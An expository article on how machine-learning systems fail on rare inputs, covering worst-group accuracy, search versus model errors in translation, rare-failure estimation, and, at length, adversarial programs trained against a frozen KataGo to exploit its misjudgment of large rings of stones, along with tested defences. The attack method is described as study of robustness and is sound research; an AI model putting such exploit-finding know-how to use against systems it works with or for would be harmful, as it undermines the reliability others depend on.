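# How machine learning's approximate answers fail, and how their errors can be detected and bounded

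## What an approximate answer is and how its error is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. They choose moves in board games, mark suspicious spots on mammograms, translate text and draw pictures from descriptions. They almost always return an approximate answer, which is an output that is usually good but comes with no proof that it is correct or that nothing better exists. An exact method provably returns the correct or best answer. Many problems have exact methods, such as long division, and where one is fast enough there is little reason to accept an approximate answer.

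### Why anyone approximates

Some problems are well defined but too big to solve exactly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine the right answer to every position, but MathWorld's *Go* gives the number of legal positions, which J. Tromp worked out in 2016, as about 2.08 × 10^170. A player has roughly 250 legal moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 4 billion lines of play.

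Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved the outcome of perfect play on boards of up to 30 points. The work grew about tenfold with every two or three added points, and they estimate that solving a 6 × 6 board would take a large server about 50 days. Nobody knows whether this growth rate would hold up to the standard board's 361 points, but if it did, the work would increase by a factor with more than 100 digits.

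Reconstructing a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan from few measurements is difficult for a different reason, which is that the measurements don't contain enough information to determine the image. If an image has two pixels and the only measurement is that their brightness adds up to 10, then 5 and 5 fits, and so does 9 and 1. A faster computer would not help. Choosing among the images that fit requires knowledge of what bodies usually look like, which a learned system gets from earlier scans. A request for a story about a lighthouse keeper has no exact answer at all, because thousands of texts would satisfy it.

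Before machine learning, the usual substitute for an exact method was a hand-written rule of thumb. Chess programmers did well by adding up the values of the pieces on the board. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that counting stones fails in Go because a player can have far more stones than the opponent and later lose the whole group at once. A learned function replaces the hand-written formula. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples.

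Kharma and Schintke's program settles who wins only by proof, finding a winning answer to every legal reply. It uses a guess to decide which positions to examine first. The guess can come from a hand-written rule, based on how much room White has to make its groups safe, or from a learned function with 14 simple inputs, which the researchers fitted to positions the program had already proved. On their benchmark positions, the learned guesses cut the number of search steps by a factor of 2.8. Any weights in the learned function, even absurd ones, would lead to the same final values, because a bad guess only slows the search. Most machine learning systems give the guess itself as the answer, with no proof to correct it.

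Even a proof holds only for the exact problem it solves. On the 4 × 7 board, earlier researchers had shown that Black wins all 28 points under a simplified rule about repeated positions. Kharma and Schintke got 12 points under the stricter rule in the Chinese rulebook. The results differ because of the rule, not because of a mistake in either search.

### What training minimises

Training starts from pairs of an input x and the desired answer y, say an X-ray and a diagnosis. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the system's output f(x) is. The standard procedure then looks for the weights that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

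minimise (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The average loss counts every example equally, so it can hide failures on rare inputs. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) writes this average as a sum over groups, multiplying each group's share of the data by the average loss within that group. A group with a share of 0.0002 barely affects the total, however badly the system does on it. A tiny improvement on common inputs can therefore lower the average more than completely fixing the rare ones. The same paper also proves that if one model has the lowest possible average loss, any model with different group losses must do worse than it on at least one group. Lowering that model's loss on a rare group therefore means raising it on another.

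The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group can be large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on new pictures overall but 60.0% on its worst group. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks had classified practically every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, but had not learned a rule that carried over to new rare pictures.

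Sagawa and colleagues then trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group did worst, instead of the average loss. This alone changed nothing for hair colour. Combined with a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, it raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% for birds and 86.7% for hair colour, but lowered average accuracy by about one point.

That is a good trade, but someone must know the groups in advance and label every training example with its group. Other results are more mixed. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger pre-trained networks did better on the rare bird pictures without group labels, while *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several worst-case methods on patient data and found that none consistently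 beat ordinary training. In medicine, the relevant groups are often not recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

### One case in 5,000

A blind spot is a describable class of inputs on which a system that is good on average is reliably wrong. Suppose a system gets every case in one class wrong and everything else right. If that class makes up 1 in 5,000 cases, the blind spot lowers the system's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, to 99.98%, which is too small a drop for a sensible buyer to reject the system.

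The same system can have a different accuracy for each user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about language models in its title. If a fraction q of a user's cases belongs to the bad class, accuracy is 1 − q. If an opponent in a game knows the weakness and can steer 95% of games into it, accuracy is 5%. (Go programs that misjudge circular groups of stones have met such opponents.) At a specialist hospital that receives other hospitals' odd cases, 80% of patients might fall into the class, and the system would then be right one time in five.

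The hospital's problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or calibrated on and the data it is used on. In the hospital's case only the proportions changed, but the inputs themselves can also be new, as when a clinic buys a different scanner.

A random test set of 1,000 cases would probably have missed the problem, because it has an 82% chance of containing no example of the class (0.9998 to the power of 1,000). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 15,000 cases, and a single failure among 15,000 looks like bad luck. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in use answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 produces 200,000 daily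 failures, even without distribution shift.

The example is invented, but real errors also cluster like this. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took templates of school arithmetic problems, generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and ran three language models on them. In three of the pairings of model and template, a single value of a single variable accounted for 81% to 86% of all failures. One model could solve a problem about a juggler's coloured balls except when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, when it would calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Taking a majority vote over many runs removed the random errors but left the systematic ones, so the remaining errors were even more concentrated. The models were small, and the researchers reported only pairings with enough failures to study, so the percentages may not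 apply to other systems.

### Model error and search error

In many systems, a learned function scores candidate answers and a separate procedure searches for one with a high score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this with a toy game that has three possible moves for the player and nine scored end positions. The opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the player, so the three moves are worth 1, 2 and 1, and the player picks the second. In full-size Go, the program can examine only a small part of the game tree, and it relies on learned scores for the positions where it stops searching.

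Such a system can go wrong in two ways. In a model error, the learned scores rank a wrong answer above a right one. In a search error, the search fails to find the best-scored answer. The two look identical from outside but have different remedies. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (Niehues, Cho and colleagues, 2017) therefore separated them in machine translation, since the search needs improving if search errors are frequent, and the model does if they are rare.

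Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, managed to count them exactly, also for translation. Their model built a German sentence word by word, giving each possible next word a probability that depends on the English source x and on the words so far. The score of a whole translation y is the sum of the logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …

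Translation systems can't list every possible sentence, so they use beam search. They keep, say, the ten best beginnings, extend each by one word, and keep the ten best again. This can discard a beginning that would have led to the highest-scoring sentence. To find out how often that happens, Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search. Every logarithm in the sum is negative, so a score can only fall as the sentence grows, and the search can safely abandon any beginning that already scores below a complete translation it has found.

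For 57.7% of 2,169 test sentences, beam search missed the translation that the model scored highest. Exact search always finds that translation, but its output was much worse. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, dropped from 30.3 to 2.1, because the model scored the empty translation highest for 51.8% of the sentences. For example, if each word in a ten-word translation has a probability of one half, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.001, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.002 scores higher.

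The search errors had therefore been masking a model error. The share of sentences whose highest-scored translation was empty varied with the network (Stahlberg and Byrne found 25.8% for a larger one), and translation systems have changed a great deal since. But with any learned score, exact search returns the answer with the highest score, which may not be the best answer.

Programs that write stories or generate pictures usually sample an output at random from learned probabilities instead of searching for the single best one. The term "search error" therefore fits them only loosely, but a bad output can still come from either bad probabilities or an unlucky draw.

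### The measures

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all answers | 3 wrong out of 100: 3% |
| Optimality gap | (cost of the answer − lowest possible cost) ÷ lowest possible cost | a 102 km route where the shortest is 100 km: 2% |
| Sensitivity | ill people whom the test flags ÷ all ill people | 54 of 60: 90% |
| Specificity | healthy people whom the test clears ÷ all healthy people | 9,443 of 9,940: 95% |
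| Calibration | agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right | of 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, about 800 are right |
| Coverage | share of cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the true one | the true diagnosis is on the list for 90 of 100 patients: 90% |

The medical rows describe a hypothetical screening of 10,000 people, 60 of them ill. A program that declares everybody healthy would have an error rate of just 0.6% but a sensitivity of zero, which is why doctors want both sensitivity and specificity. Because the illness is rare, most of the alarms from the test in the table are false. It flags 54 ill people and 497 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value, the fraction of alarms that are real, is only about one in ten. Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare programs across all thresholds, researchers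 use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 for random guessing).

When the goal is to minimize a quantity such as route length, a lower limit on that quantity bounds the optimality gap even when the best answer is unknown. If no route can be shorter than 99 km, a 102 km route is at most about 3% longer than the shortest one.

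A program can be well calibrated or have high coverage and still be useless. If 0.6% of the people screened are ill, a program that gives everyone a 0.6% chance of being ill is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who is ill. A list of every known disease has 100% coverage but doesn't narrow down the diagnosis. Both measures are also averages, so a program can score well on either while failing on a type of case that makes up 1 in 5,000.

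### Detecting, estimating and bounding

A system's error rate does not show whether a particular answer is wrong. To detect an error in one answer, a checker needs something to compare it with, such as a second reader's judgment, the source text or a proof. The system's confidence is a poor substitute, because a system can be confidently wrong about a whole class of inputs. Some hospitals' software could instead raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle changes in how a machine takes the image can worsen results without setting off such alarms.

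Estimating an error rate means sampling cases that resemble those in use and counting the failures. This works well until failures become rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using a model that is about to be released to replay past conversations, in a study of about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were decent, typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

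Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a targeted search finds failures that random sampling misses but doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester chose inputs likely to cause failures. Reweighting the results partly solves this. If the tester draws an input 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this reweighting, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. The tester must still be able to specify how often each input normally occurs, which is simple for arithmetic templates but hard for patients.

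Bounding an error means stating an upper limit for it and the conditions under which that limit holds. The simplest bound comes from a test in which n independent random cases produce no failure, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 cases that limit is 0.3%, fifteen times the rate in the example above, so passing the test does not rule out the blind spot.

A proof is much stronger because it covers the specific answer in question, but it also has conditions. Kharma and Schintke put the risk at no more than 2 in 10^16 that a mix-up in their program's stored results had corrupted any of their values, and they named bugs and faulty hardware as the remaining dangers. Statistical guarantees fall between the two. For example, a list of diagnoses may be guaranteed to contain the right one for at least 90% of patients, provided that future patients resemble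 those used to calibrate the method. Such a guarantee allows up to 10% of cases to be wrong, and the 1 in 5,000 could be among them every time.

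## Go programs that misjudge circular groups

The best Go programs are stronger than any human player, but they misjudge large groups of stones that form a closed ring, and a person who knows this can beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the weakness by training a program solely to defeat KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019 (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though a novice can beat it.

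### Groups, liberties and eyes

Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the board's lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a pair of adjacent stones there has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty point surrounded by a group. The opponent can play there only if it is the group's last liberty, in which case the move captures the group. Otherwise the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. A surrounded group without two eyes is usually dead. It can survive only by capturing some of the stones around it before it runs out of liberties, so both players have to count liberties correctly.

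### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo has a neural network that takes a position as input and returns a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo could play the move with the highest probability, but it plays much better when a tree search refines both estimates first.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To find the next position to add, it walks down the tree from the current position. On KataGo's own turns, it always takes the move for which this sum is largest:

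average value after the move + α × policy of the move × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n)

N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, including this one, n is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the walk uses the same method to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the walk leaves the tree, the network evaluates the new position, and that evaluation is included in the averages of all the moves that led there.

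The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly examined. Suppose N is 101 and α is 1. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 79 positions behind it, so its sum is 0.60 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80, or about 0.66. Move B has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.3 and 19 positions behind it, so its sum is 0.55 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 20, or 0.70. The next walk therefore takes B, although A has the better average. Each walk counts as one visit, and after a fixed number of visits KataGo normally plays the move it has examined most.

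KataGo learns from games it plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search chose, and the value towards the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. Its training would have taken a single V100 graphics processor at least 15,881 days.

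Without search, this version plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits they put its Elo rating, on a scale where rating differences predict results, at about 4,500, when the best human had 3,845. A gap of that size predicts about 98% wins. KataGo did not earn this rating by playing top professionals. The researchers derived it from a chain of comparisons between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. (Being better than people is also not the same as playing perfectly, which exact endgame solvers make it possible to check.)

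### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attacking program, or adversary, has a smaller network of the same design as KataGo's, with random initial weights. It trains by playing against a frozen KataGo, whose weights no longer change, instead of against itself. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search uses KataGo's policy network to supply the opponent's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

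An adversary that began with random play would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo that played without search. They moved on to a stronger opponent whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, which was 50% at first and 75% later. By the end, KataGo was using 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass in a row, and under the scoring rules KataGo was using, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it, even ones that can't avoid capture. The adversary secured one corner and left such stones elsewhere. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training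 used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, but KataGo won only three of the games.

The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. (The rule is sometimes wrong, because in some standoffs whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is correct.) When the researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, they got an adversary that builds rings.

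This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary used 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

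In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, the adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated winning chance is over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts building a small square block that looks dead, and KataGo's stones go on to surround it. The adversary then takes more than 100 moves to surround those stones, which by now form a ring. Up to move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

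This is a model error, since the value network scores a lost position as a won one. More search can correct it only if the search reaches the capture. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, each at KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at its original 1,600 visits, but at 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight. More training let the adversary win with captures that lay further ahead. In a sample of games that the final adversary won against ten million visits, KataGo's losing mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. In five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion visits per position.

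### Novices, other programs and a human imitator

A team member who was new to Go beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also let the public play the adversary on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Giving each player a single rating can't capture this cycle, so KataGo's Elo rating is a poor predictor of its results against the adversary.

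The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. The rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its new opponents'.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, an independent version of KataGo. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, too. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs. More than one set of weights therefore has the blind spot,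 and players can exploit it without memorising move sequences.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong. A person can count a group's liberties by going through its stones and counting each empty neighbouring point once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer spreads information about a point only to the points directly around it. Information from the far end of a large group takes dozens of layers to arrive.

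Wu suspects that the network has learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one side and passes the sum to the other. In a row of four stones with 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties, the totals going right are 2, 3, 3 and 6. Totals also travel left, so the second stone receives 2 from its left and 3 from its right, and adds its own 1 to get the correct total of 6. The method also works for tree-shaped groups, because only one path connects any two stones, so each stone counts each liberty once.

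In a ring, the totals have no end point, so they keep growing. If 12 stones surround a 2 × 2 block and have only two liberties left, a total passed around the ring in one direction is 2 after one lap, 4 after two and 6 after three, because each lap counts the same two liberties again. A group that is close to capture then looks comfortably safe. To count correctly, the network would have to track where each part of a total came from, which takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn.

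Networks handle small rings well, such as the stones around a single eye, because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape and nearly every game contains examples. Large rings are very rare. Wu estimates that a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons occurs naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting method that fails on large rings is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games. Training minimises the average loss, and a better method would reduce that loss by almost nothing.

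Wu was more than 70% confident that this is qualitatively what happens. He inferred it from the network's behaviour, not from its weights. His main evidence is that the misjudgment usually disappears when he edits a position so that the ring no longer closes, even if the group inside it remains surrounded. Another user doubted that this fully explained the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles inner liberties well except when a large ring surrounds them, the ring must be what matters.

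Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by as little as the colour of one stone, a difference that closed or broke the ring without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. The network's internal signals also diverged sharply in a few places about two thirds of the way through its layers, and later training on ring positions changed the signals in the same places. This roughly locates the problem but does not show that the network counts in laps.

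### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the blind spot:

- **Seeded positions.** Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games has started from positions that already contain rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
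- **A different network.** They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer.

Most of the results in the table come from the longer 2024 version of the paper. The last column compares the adversary's training compute with that of the program it attacks. The adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

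| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
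| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
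| Vision transformer | original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues have 14%, because the two papers estimate KataGo's training compute differently.)

Seeding worked well against the attacks it targeted. The original adversary lost all 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two newer adversaries to the training games, and by May one adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. But each time, the researchers could retrain an adversary to win again with a slightly different ring. For the May 2024 network, the retraining itself took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network.

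In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. The mistake is strange because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would not help KataGo even without the rule. Unlike the ring attacks, this one works poorly when KataGo searches more. Still, KataGo's weaknesses are not limited to rings, and repairing known ones one at a time may leave others in place.

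In the second defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of its games. The adversary from the ninth round still beat it, and so did a new one trained without any of the networks from the rounds in between. When KataGo searched more, the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. All these adversaries built rings, but the rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. To a human, the differences are subtle and hardly affect how to defend.

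The second defence also had a drawback, because training against the adversaries made the network worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the defended network lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it had started from.

Such a test can also mislead. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth of the nine rounds did poorly against the networks they were supposed to beat, so the networks looked robust. The adversary from the ninth round then beat all of those networks. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a network has no weakness, because the attacker's training may have got stuck.

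The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but the researchers did not test them because their attack software would have needed changes. The results therefore do not show whether KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026 still misjudge rings.

### What the transformer leaves of the explanation

According to Wu, convolutional networks easily learn a faulty way of counting because they pass information only between neighbouring points, and large rings are too rare in the training games for the network to learn a better way. At the time, he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, since nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

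Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely through games against itself. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time when it used 65,536 visits per move. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the blind spot.

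That seems right if it means replacing the convolutional network is not enough. The transformer's failure doesn't prove that Wu is wrong about how KataGo counts, because two kinds of network can fail on the same positions for different reasons. A transformer could also learn to pass totals from stone to stone, since nothing in its training rewards a better method. The comparison is also limited because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, against more than 41,000 for the May 2024 KataGo. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would get rings right.

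Scarce data is a more plausible explanation. The transformer also learned from self-play, where large rings were presumably just as rare. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play for a related reason. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. If both sides misjudge rings, neither has a reason to build one as a trap, so the mistake goes unpunished. Scarce data would also explain why seeding a few tenths of a percent of the training games was enough to change KataGo's judgment of many ring positions within two months.

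But a shortage of rings in the training games cannot be the whole problem. In the second defence, nearly a fifth of the training games were against an opponent that builds rings, and the network still lost to new kinds of ring. Either the examples were not varied enough, or the network learned to recognise particular rings instead of how to count the liberties of any ring, which a human beginner can learn from a single explanation.

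### Does it take a contrived opponent?

One could object that these losses are poor evidence of how KataGo performs in normal use. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for about a million games, and perhaps any player would lose to an opponent with that much preparation. Few people would build such rings by accident. Simple odd strategies, such as playing random moves along the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves, hardly ever beat the patched KataGo, even when it plays without search. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them.

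The objection is mostly correct for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a ring of the dangerous kind, and KataGo will not misjudge all of these. But when it does misjudge one, it gives no warning. In one of the rare professional games with a large ring, an unseeded KataGo could have given the losing side a 99% chance of winning.

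The comparison with a well-prepared human opponent is less convincing. Preparation might help a strong player beat the world champion, but it would not help a novice, because the champion would not overlook threats that a novice can see. Tseng and colleagues turn this into a test, calling a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never take over from it for some moves and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs passes. An amateur could stop the ring attacks practically every time by capturing the weak group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the stones.

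The objection fails when an opponent knows of the weakness and wants to win, because the opponent then builds rings on purpose, however rarely they occur naturally. Finding the strategy took thousands of GPU-days, but Pelrine's games showed that a player can use it without any GPU time. Keeping a program's weights secret does not protect it either. Tseng and colleagues list two closed programs, FineArt and Golaxy, among those that the ring attack defeats.

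## Games whose perfect play is known

In a solved game, the result of every position under perfect play is known, so a computer can count a program's mistakes without an opponent. A mistake is any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. By contrast, it took a specially trained opponent to expose KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones, because ordinary opponents did not punish them.

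When Romein and Bal solved the board game awari, two of the best programs had a reputation for almost perfect play. In fact, they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, as Husna and Müller (2025) recall in *Analysing KataGo*.

### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, chosen from several. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901.

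The solution uses the nim-sum. To calculate it, write the size of each heap in binary and look at each column. If the number of ones in a column is odd, that digit of the nim-sum is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
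| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, which makes the nim-sum zero.

A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero wins with perfect play. The opponent must change exactly one heap, which changes at least one of its binary digits and makes the nim-sum nonzero. The player can then always restore it to zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column that has an odd number of 1s, and flipping that heap's digits in every such column. This makes the heap smaller, so it is a legal move. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so only the player who keeps leaving zero can take the last counter.

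### Parity

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of a count, that is, whether the count is odd or even. Suppose a board has 100 places, each holding one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. If one place is hidden and is equally likely to be full or empty, someone who sees the other 99 still knows nothing about who is winning. In Go, by contrast, a player who is far ahead on the visible part of the board is probably winning.

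This makes parity hard to learn from examples. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and it makes progress when a partly correct rule does somewhat better than guessing. When the digits are random, a rule that ignores even one of them does no better than guessing, so there is little to guide the first steps.

### A program that teaches itself Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested whether a program could learn to play Nim well by playing against itself. (The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in March 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).) Like KataGo, the program has a policy, a value and a tree search, and it uses the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The researchers trained it separately on boards with 5, 6 and 7 heaps, of sizes 1, 3, 5 and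 so on. They then used the nim-sum to check how often the value network correctly judged whether the player to move was winning.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | Value accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 94% |

Zhou and Riis compare these accuracies with the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column is a tougher comparison, calculated from the nim-sum with every position counted equally. With five heaps, only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero, so a program that called every position winning would also be right 90% of the time. The network's 90% is therefore weak evidence that it learned the rule. Training did little to favor calling every position winning on the bigger boards, because the players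 alternate and one of them wins, so about half of the positions in a self-play game are labeled "winning".

With five heaps, the policy network's top-ranked move was a winning move much more often than a random move would be, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than random.

The researchers also calculated an Elo rating for each version of the program from its games against all the earlier versions. The ratings rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, they rose until about the 420th round of training and then levelled off. Although its value network still could not distinguish winning positions from losing ones, the seven-heap program had become better at beating its predecessors, which had not learned the nim-sum either.

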